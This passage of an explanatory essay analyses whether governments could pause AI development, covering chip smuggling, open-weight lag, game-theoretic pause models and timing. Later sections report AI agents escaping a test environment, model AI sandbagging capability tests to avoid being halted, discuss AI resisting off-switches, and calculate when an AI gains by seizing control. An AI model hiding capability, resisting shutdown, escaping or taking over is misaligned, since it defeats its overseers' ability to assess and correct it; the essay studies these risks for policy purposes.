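Developers are also learning to train models without a large site. Barnett cites a 72-billion-parameter model that a group trained in 2026 on computers linked only by the internet. If dangerous models could be trained this way, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the permitted cluster size, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each measure would make the agreement more intrusive, and a skilled group might disguise its traffic.

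### Chips that governments can't find

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

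The uncertainty matters as much to an inspector as the total, because the high and low estimates differ by 1.3 million chips, enough for thirteen training runs of 100,000 chips each. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two independent methods to estimate all the compute available to China, including chips it rents abroad. Both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident of that figure only to within a factor of ten.

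Smugglers have also found ways around audits. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* describes a March 2026 US indictment over $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China. Prosecutors say the defendants showed auditors substitute servers and moved identification labels onto them. An auditor who only counted machines and checked labels might have found nothing wrong.

Many smuggled chips, however, may be in ordinary commercial data centres that the Chinese government could inspect. Smuggled chips would endanger an agreement mainly if Beijing chose to conceal them, or if it declared them all and Washington didn't believe it.

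Most of the world's chips are in places where they are easier to track. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But they also report that new capacity doubles every nine months. If 1% of new chips went untracked, the number missed would double every nine months too. A government could therefore track 99% of chips and still miss enough for a large training run.

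### Models that anyone can download

The time that open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models limits how long a dangerous capability could stay in a few companies' hands. Estimates of this lag in 2026 range from three to ten months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI put the average at four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the October lag in hacking skills at six to seven months.

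*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Even on those, a government would have less than a year between the first closed model with a dangerous skill and a downloadable one that matched it.

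For some tasks the gap is already small. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes tests in which the evaluation company Vals asked models to break into simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved customers met about 81% of the objectives, and a downloadable model from DeepSeek met 73%. Each attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

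A model could also escape its developer's control without anyone releasing it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. The break-in shows that a leading developer's barriers can fail, but Barnett's pathway requires much more. An AI system would have to obtain its own computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt when people tried to shut it down.

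Stopping a dangerous system with those abilities could be extremely hard. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. These measures would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect, and they might still fail, since some data centres have shielding against such pulses.

### Dependence on AI

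Governments could keep every technical means of controlling AI but find them too costly to use. According to Epoch AI's page listing Isabel Juniewicz's work, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Much of this investment depends on models continuing to improve. A pause that let people keep using existing models would spare most customers but could still ruin some investors.

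Businesses are also coming to rely on AI. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found that 73% of large companies have adopted closed models and 57% use open ones. Open models weaken one means of government control, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers keeps it even if a government orders the developer to cut off access. Saving money is reason enough to switch. The European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews.

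Barnett expects AI companies to use their growing wealth to lobby against restraint, and perhaps to use their own models to sway public opinion. Barnett cites the advocacy group Public Citizen, which counted one in four federal lobbyists as working on AI. Public opinion could also shift towards restraint if AI destroys jobs or criminals use it to cause harm. This is a good reason to think political losses are easier to reverse than technical ones, although a government that changed its mind late might no longer have the technical means of control.

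### Reasons to expect some control to last

The capability needed to cause a catastrophe may rise over time, although the arithmetic of algorithmic progress assumes that it stays the same. A model that could have overwhelmed the defences of 2026 may be harmless in 2030, when companies and governments have much stronger models of their own. Someone who trained such a model on 100 hidden chips in 2030 would be years behind everyone with a large data centre. This argument works best for contests such as hacking, where the defenders can use AI too. It is much weaker for a harm that needs only one success and has no quick defence, such as an engineered pandemic.

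Some dangerous uses of AI may also still need a lot of computing after training. A model that has to generate long chains of reasoning, or run as thousands of copies at once, can do little on eight chips. Barnett accepts that if dangerous uses need this much computing, they may be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

Defenders have been improving. Mediafax describes a paper on thirteen large American companies that received early access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. The companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than would be expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not use the model. Compared with 26 large companies from outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic chose which companies got access, so differences between the companies may explain some of the gain. After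 a run of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert (2026) judged in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that more people and resources were going into fixing them.

Attackers can learn from the fixes, though. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, an open-weight model studied security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. It then built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to deliver fixes quickly as well as find the flaws.

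Governments and companies can also rebuild some of the controls they have lost. In 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Chinese developer Zhipu delayed new models as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American developers have also made their models harder to distil. By one projection, these measures together could widen the Chinese lag to as much as nine months.

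Chip tracking may improve. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia is introducing software to help it detect smuggling. Two bills that would add controls on chip exports also have bipartisan support in Congress. Smuggled chips will matter less as they wear out and newer ones outperform them. A government that improved its tracking now could therefore recover much of its control over hardware within several years, but it could not recall models that people had already downloaded.

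## Whether rival states could keep a pause

Governments could slow AI by tracking chips and limiting training, but no single government can do this for the whole world. If the United States stopped training more capable models, China could carry on, and within a year or two the best models might be Chinese. AI would still be gaining power over people, and the United States would also be losing power to China. Humanity may therefore be able to reverse its loss of power only if states act together.

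A government that pauses alone falls behind its rival in return for a small and uncertain gain in human control over AI. If every government reasons this way, they all continue, even if each would prefer that everyone paused.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to beat China to AI as capable as people. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Those who want to race believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, racing is dangerous in three ways.

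- A rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might hold back if it hadn't noticed the danger, if the project stayed secret, or if it expected to win. But a rival that expects to win is close behind, so the leader has no time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack.
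- The country that built the system could lose control of it. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner, and a decisive lead probably requires such fast progress that safety work could not keep up.
- The few people who controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions. An American victory could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

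Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above about 11%, so even poor inspections might give the state enough confidence to do so.

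That threshold is low because a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, *p* would have to exceed 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever it expected the other to do. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot solve.

The argument is strongest against people who hold both starting beliefs. It is weaker against a government that races for economic growth, or that expects AI to shift military power gradually. Even a government that fears losing control may race if it fears its rival more. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will race.

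### Gan's model of a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long two rival countries could keep a pause that either might secretly break. One country leads the other by six months. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it must close the last of the gap mainly through its own slower research.

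If the gap is *G*, the follower's own research speed is *a*, and learning from the leader closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month, the follower catches up after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ* months. This simple version of the model ignores the acceleration of research. In it, a follower that at first gets about 80% of its progress from the leader takes twice its lag to catch up. Gan assumes a catch-up time of 12 months, based on a figure from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In the full model, this implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader.

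A leading country therefore has some room to act alone, but how much depends mostly on whether the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's AI. If it does, racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario. If the leader stops for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. If the follower's AI remains dangerous, the leader's pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%.

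A joint pause can last longer than 12 months because neither country falls behind. But Gan assumes that both keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research speed would double every year. A follower that broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The leader's response window (the time it has to act once its rival starts cheating) shrinks accordingly, although neither country's models have improved. An inspector who takes ten months to discover cheating would be in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

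Gan then gives each government a choice between keeping the pause and secretly breaking it:

- Breaking the pause without a response from the rival is worth 3.2.
- Keeping it is worth 2.5 if the rival does the same.
- Racing is worth 1.0 if both race.
- Waiting while the rival races is worth 0.6.

Without inspections, both governments would race. Inspections can deter cheating because a country that discovers it in time can restart its own program, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. A 32% chance of timely discovery is just enough, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is roughly the payoff from keeping the pause. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

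As the response window shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of catching a cheat in time, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for inspections than it gains by avoiding a race. In Gan's example, that gain is 1.5, and the cost of inspections reaches it when the window falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
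|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's compute and relies on its own research | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

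Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. The model's range ends at 31.8 months because too little of the planned 36-month pause then remains for a state that cheats to catch up. The pause could fail even before these dates, because both governments will race if each expects the other to.

Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute for illustration, and assumed that the leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating. Changing these assumptions can shift the date considerably. For example, the payoffs imply a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the scenario puts that risk at 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not be a deterrent. Safety research would make the threat believable after about six months, and the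 pause could then hold only until month 10.4. The finding that the window shrinks is much more reliable than any of the dates, as long as compute keeps growing.

The payoffs also help to explain the disagreement with Katzke and Futerman, because whether a government would keep a pause depends largely on how dangerous it thinks its own AI is. Gan assumes that a country racing alone runs a 20% risk of catastrophe. If its government put that risk above 34%, racing alone would be worth less than the 2.5 it gets from the pause, and it would prefer to keep the pause even if nobody could catch it cheating.

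### What a cap on compute would change

Gan doesn't report a case in which compute stops growing, but the same equations cover it. If both countries stopped adding chips at the start of the pause, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, no matter when it cheated. That is more than twice the 6.9 months the agreement needs. If they stopped after a year, the catch-up time would stay at about 10 months. If they waited two years, it would stay at about 6.5 months, which is too short.

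An earlier cap would therefore help the agreement more. It would also have to cover hidden chips, and better algorithms could still shorten the window. A cap would hurt chipmakers and everyone who wanted more computing for existing models, so governments might find it harder to accept than a pause in training.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the forecasters at AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for a pause. They call it Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and to open their AI research to each other. They raise a shared limit on capability until 2035, then pause at the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level help researchers find ways to make stronger systems safe, and development resumes in 2040.

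Inspectors would track and monitor chips much as in the agreement Scher and colleagues propose. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the forecasters expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and think a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage. In its notes, *additional research for plan a*, the team describes "substantial uncertainty" about such projects.

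China might accept the agreement because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. But the tie could also make the agreement harder to keep. Plan A would make algorithms public and let China nearly match American compute, and in Gan's model, rivals that are more alike have less time to respond to cheating. Slower growth in compute would give them more time. Plan A's compute would grow by about 60% a year in the late 2030s, compared with fourfold a year in Gan's example. In Gan's equations, that change alone extends the 18.9 months to a little over five years, about as long as the planned pause. If China had caught up, the pause would fail much sooner.

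A failed pause could be more dangerous than no pause, because compute would keep growing during it, though more slowly. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the forecasters' own estimate, ten times as much compute would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same progress could take less than a day.

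Plan A proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, while China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them permission. If either side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres.

Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy factories and robots, or the United States could soon rebuild. China would suffer enormous economic damage and might still lose the race, because the Americans could have copied their models elsewhere. If China hesitated for a few days, it might strike too late.

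Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, which is to stop building chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if the plan went badly, whereas they would struggle to destroy chips that their economies had come to rely on. But better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Larger models may also be safer than cleverer ones, if they do more of their reasoning in text that people can read.

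The forecasters put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since slowing American research would also slow the Chinese research that builds on it. Gan's 81% figure supports this advice but depends on an assumed catch-up time.

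In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that inspections cannot give either government a reason to keep accepting the deal as its leaders and relative power change. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, some of the core work on inspection has not begun or is behind schedule.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals that can't agree on a pause might still deter each other from racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Copeland would class this as a hard-line policy short of war, and such policies risk starting a war that nobody intended.

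Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its project, so a government must judge from incomplete intelligence how close the rival is. It could provoke a needless conflict by acting too early, or let the rival finish by waiting too long. The threat of sabotage also gives each side a reason to hide and protect its data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

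Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that states would go to war over AI under present conditions. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly.

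The leading country could instead try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another state's survival. Such a promise is hard to make credible, which is known as the commitment problem. A penalty for breaking it that looks large today might seem trivial to a country with overwhelming power, and a later president might not share the current one's intentions. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure whether AI can give a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain that advantage, or whether it would use the advantage against them. Partial reassurance might be enough to stop those rivals from attacking.

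### What made START last

The treaties that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons are useful evidence about what makes restraint last. START was in force from 1994 to 2009 and New START from 2011 to 2026, each about three times as long as Plan A's pause. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each to inspect the other 18 times a year.

Gan cites an American assessment from 1989 that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and responding in time. The size of the nuclear arsenals made the last two easier. A hundred hidden warheads would not have let either superpower destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Building enough to do so would have taken years, and satellites would probably have spotted the work. There was therefore a long time to respond, however long the treaty had been in force, whereas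 under an AI pause that time would shrink as compute grew.

Missiles were also easy to tell apart from civilian goods. Katzke and Futerman cite research that arms control works best when weapons are this easy to distinguish and the technology is not widely integrated into the economy, because inspectors then learn fewer secrets. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That is harder to believe now that ordinary companies also use the most capable models to write software. Gan's monitoring cost doesn't include the loss of secrets.

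New START ended because of politics, not because anyone discovered a secret build-up. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during its war in Ukraine. Even then, Russia said it would respect the limits until the treaty expired. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that restraint can survive weak inspections when both sides still want it, but also Friedman's warning that inspections can't make states want to continue.

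Keeping to START's limits cost neither country much economic growth, whereas an AI pause could be very expensive. But Kokotajlo points out that a country's AI might turn on it, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do, so each government has its own reason to hold back.

### Talks and proposals in late 2026

By late 2026 Washington and Beijing were discussing AI but had announced no joint limit on its development. After a summit in September, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said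 the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

American companies made more specific proposals. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and could raise the limits as safeguards improved. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and said that it lost ground to competitors as a result. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's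 *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation. The companies thus face the states' problem on a smaller scale, since any company that slows down may fall behind rivals that do not.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Powerful skills in hacking and mathematics appeared once it fell below 0.8. He argues that this one number has tracked progress for years, while ordinary tests soon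 become too easy.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* ("Anthropic responds to OpenAI's 'AI speed limit' initiative"), Kaplan compared these scores, which cover only the first stage of training, with an index of what the finished models can do.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
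|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. o3's advantage comes from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Kaplan warned that a perplexity limit would push companies to rely on this stage even more, and that flawed rewards can teach a model to get high scores in unwanted ways. Developers could also manipulate perplexity scores. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. He still considers perplexity useful as one measure among several.

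Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the companies. Companies would also wait before using a new model to build its successor. These checks would catch more than perplexity does, but they need close access to the models, so a foreign government would find them harder to carry out than counting chips. InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify even OpenAI's perplexity scores. Limits on training compute are easier to check but can miss capable models. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, so a treaty with that limit would not have stopped them.

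## Whether to stop AI now or later, when the ability to stop may lapse

Even governments that could agree on a pause would have to decide when to start it. If they stop too early, they give up useful AI for nothing, and if they wait too long, they may no longer be able to stop. Humanity's loss of power could be reversible today but not in five years, because governments could lose track of chips or training could become so cheap that they can't police it.

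The naval power that has stopped building ships faces a similar choice. It can wait to see whether its neighbour becomes a threat, and has little reason to act drastically, if its shipyards are sure to stay open, but if they are about to close, it must order ships now or lose the chance. It could also pay to keep the yards open without ordering ships, which may cost far less than a new fleet.

### A two-period example

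Suppose governments can halt AI development now or wait. Halting causes a loss of 0.1 whenever they do it, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 1. There is a 20% chance that continuing will prove dangerous, and governments find out only later. If it does, they halt if they still can, with a loss of 0.1; otherwise, the catastrophe happens.

If *L* is the chance of losing the ability to stop AI later, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × [*L* × 1 + (1 − *L*) × 0.1], or 0.02 + 0.18*L*. Halting now loses 0.1 for certain, so waiting is better unless *L* is above about 44%.

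| Chance of losing the ability to halt | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice | Most worth paying to cut that chance to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | Wait | Nothing |
| 20% | 0.056 | Wait | 0.018 |
| 40% | 0.092 | Wait | 0.054 |
| 60% | 0.128 | Halt now | 0.062 |
| 100% | 0.200 | Halt now | 0.062 |

AI is equally dangerous in every row. If governments are sure to keep the ability to halt AI, the expected loss from waiting is a fifth of the loss from halting now, because there is a four-in-five chance that they never need to halt. If they are certain to lose that ability, the expected loss from waiting is twice the loss from halting now.

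The 44% threshold depends on how likely the danger is. If continuing had a 50% chance of proving dangerous, governments should halt once *L* passed 11%. If the chance were below 10%, halting now would not be worthwhile even if this were the last opportunity.

A late warning has the same effect as a lost ability to halt. Suppose governments have a 30% chance of learning of the danger too late and an independent 20% chance of losing control of the chips. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, which almost reaches the threshold. Scher and colleagues reject waiting partly because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities.

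### Paying to keep the ability to halt

Governments could also pay for measures that make a later halt more likely to work, such as registering chips and training inspectors. These measures don't stop anyone from developing AI. If the chance of losing the ability to halt is 60%, and spending 0.03 cuts it to 10%, waiting costs 0.068 in total, which is better than halting now. Such measures can be worth funding even if a government thinks it will probably never need to halt.

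Economists call the ability to delay a decision until more is known a real option. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, a firm should usually expect more than a bare profit before making an investment it can't undo, because waiting has value. But this reasoning applies only if the right to act later is credible and the possible loss is limited. Governments have no guarantee that they could halt AI later, and the loss from a catastrophe might be unlimited. Continuing AI development may also be harder to undo than stopping it, since governments can lift a halt but can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

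### When a pause does the most good

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) compares pauses in AI development that start at different times. The scenario covers 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly all mental work. For development at full speed, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

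A 12-month pause at the start cuts that chance to 15% if developers move their computing from capability research to safety research. A later pause helps less, because developers have by then taken some of the risky steps and the models in use during the pause are more dangerous. After about month 17, each extra month of pausing adds more risk than it removes.

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings also go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early findings go out of date, the best time to start the pause is month 9. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. This three-point gain is small compared with the 75% risk of never pausing. With these figures, a government should pause immediately if it sees more than about a 6% chance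 of losing the ability to pause during those nine months.

All of this assumes that safety research works, and nobody has measured how productive it is. If it achieved nothing, a slower schedule would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and one of the slowdowns Gan studies would raise the risk by about five percentage points.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He considers only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die each day. If superintelligence could cure ageing and raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, launching it would give them a longer average remaining lifespan than never launching it, even at a 97% risk of killing everyone. When waiting makes AI safer, some delay is often better still, but usually less than ten years.

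These deaths, about 62 million a year or 0.75% of the world's population, give a rough idea of the harm a halt might do. If AI would have prevented all of them, a halt of about 13 years would lead to a tenth as many deaths as human extinction. The comparison excludes future generations, which Bostrom leaves for later work. Counting them would make extinction worse. A late pause also depends on governments still being able to impose one when AI is at its most capable. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

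### Halting because later terms look worse

People might also halt AI because they expect it to treat them worse once it is stronger. Mohseni models this as a bargain in two periods. In the first, people and AI agree on how to divide resources. People can then halt AI and keep that agreement, or let AI become more capable and bargain again. They halt AI if they expect the second agreement to leave them worse off than the first. Greater AI independence, greater AI bargaining power, or a greater loss to people if bargaining fails can only make them more likely to halt it.

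Such a halt can be wasteful for both sides. In one of Mohseni's calculations, people hold all the resources in the first period, and AI has made those resources three times as productive as before AI. In the second period, AI is 50 times as capable, and resources in human hands are ten times as productive as before AI. People would then need only 30% of the resources to live as well as in the first period, leaving 70% for AI. But people have no reason to expect a much stronger AI to leave them 30%, so they halt.

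A binding promise by the AI in the first period to leave people at least 30% would solve this. Mohseni proves that if AI can commit to a later share, people halt only when no later division would be better for both sides than halting. But the AI might become clever enough to defeat whatever enforces the promise. The terms would also reflect each side's bargaining power when they made the agreement. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind AI while people can still halt it.

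Partial alignment can make wasteful halts more common. In the same calculations, they occurred in 65% of the possible second periods when AI gave no weight to human welfare, and in 86% when the weight was 0.8. An AI that gives some weight to human welfare offers people a better deal at first, so they have more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts disappeared only when the weight rose above about 0.995. These percentages are shares of the cases Mohseni chose, not forecasts.

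In the model, people have only one chance to halt AI. If they could also halt it later and return to the old terms, they would have much less reason to halt it now. A secure ability to halt AI later could therefore prevent some of the waste that a promise from the AI could prevent.

### Why AI might hide its capability

A government that waits to stop AI needs to know how capable AI has become. But if it halts any system that proves highly capable, every such system that values continuing to run has a reason to do badly on tests. Mohseni shows that such a system gains by hiding its capability if it gives up less than (1 − *η*)*V* to do so, where *V* is the value it places on continuing and *η* is the chance that testers catch it hiding. If *V* is 10 and testers catch half of all attempts, the system gains by hiding whenever it gives up less than 5. If they catch 90%, it still gains when it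 gives up less than 1.

In this model, an aligned AI also hides its capability, because it expects to do more good by continuing. Catching an AI hiding its ability would therefore reveal nothing about whether it was aligned. The result holds only if highly capable systems are fairly rare, because otherwise people would stop trusting low scores. It also assumes that AI systems know the rule and care about continuing. Researchers have made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, but that doesn't show that models would choose to do so for their own ends.

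Mohseni advises governments not to base a halt on capability alone. A limit on training compute partly avoids the problem, because checking compliance doesn't depend on the model's answers. Governments would probably still want tests to catch capable models that needed little compute.

### Goldstein on war between AI and people

Goldstein argues that shifts in power between AI and people would make war between them more likely. AI could gain power steadily as developers use more data and computing, suddenly if new abilities appear without warning, or at an accelerating rate if AI improves itself. People would have reason to fight early, since they couldn't trust a much stronger AI to keep an agreement made today. Sudden gains are especially dangerous because they leave little time to find another solution.

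AI systems might want the right to improve themselves, and people might want to keep an off-switch. These two likely disputes would be very hard to settle because any compromise would change who would win a later fight. Even limited self-improvement would strengthen AI, and accepting an off-switch would weaken it.

Goldstein would limit the growth of AI capability and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems, because a bargain struck today between people and AI would be more likely to last if the balance of power changed slowly or not at all. An AI strong enough to bargain might refuse these limits, so they would be much easier to impose while AI still depended on people.

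War could also start because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything at stake. If people think they have a 70% chance of winning, they expect to end up with 56% of the original total. If the AI thinks it has a 60% chance, it expects 48%. These expectations add up to 104%, so no division can satisfy both sides. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI's abilities are hard to measure, no such war has happened before, and many people may refuse to believe that AI could win. The problem would be worse if the AI had hidden its capability.

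Such a war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because both sides have them, but AI may have neither, and its data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems territory or political rights, so that both sides have something to lose. But either could also give AI more power, and AI's growing power is the reason people want to act early.

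Goldstein's argument applies only while people and AI are roughly matched. If AI passed through that stage in a few months, people would have little time to bargain or fight.

### The security dilemma between people and AI

An AI that is gaining power should normally wait rather than strike, as Copeland expects of any rising state, unless it expects people to stop it first. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop an AI only before it became superintelligent. People might therefore want to act early, and an AI that foresaw this might want to act even earlier. Both could have reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe.

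*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when an AI with no concern for people would gain by seizing control. The AI earns one unit of reward for each time step it runs. If it values each step 1% less than the one before, seizing control and running forever is worth 99 units, minus whatever it loses in the takeover. If it stays under human control and has a 1% chance of being shut down at each step, it can expect only about 50 units. It therefore gains by seizing control if it loses less than about 49 units in the takeover.

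The same formula shows how much the threat of shutdown matters.

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 |
| 1% | 49 |
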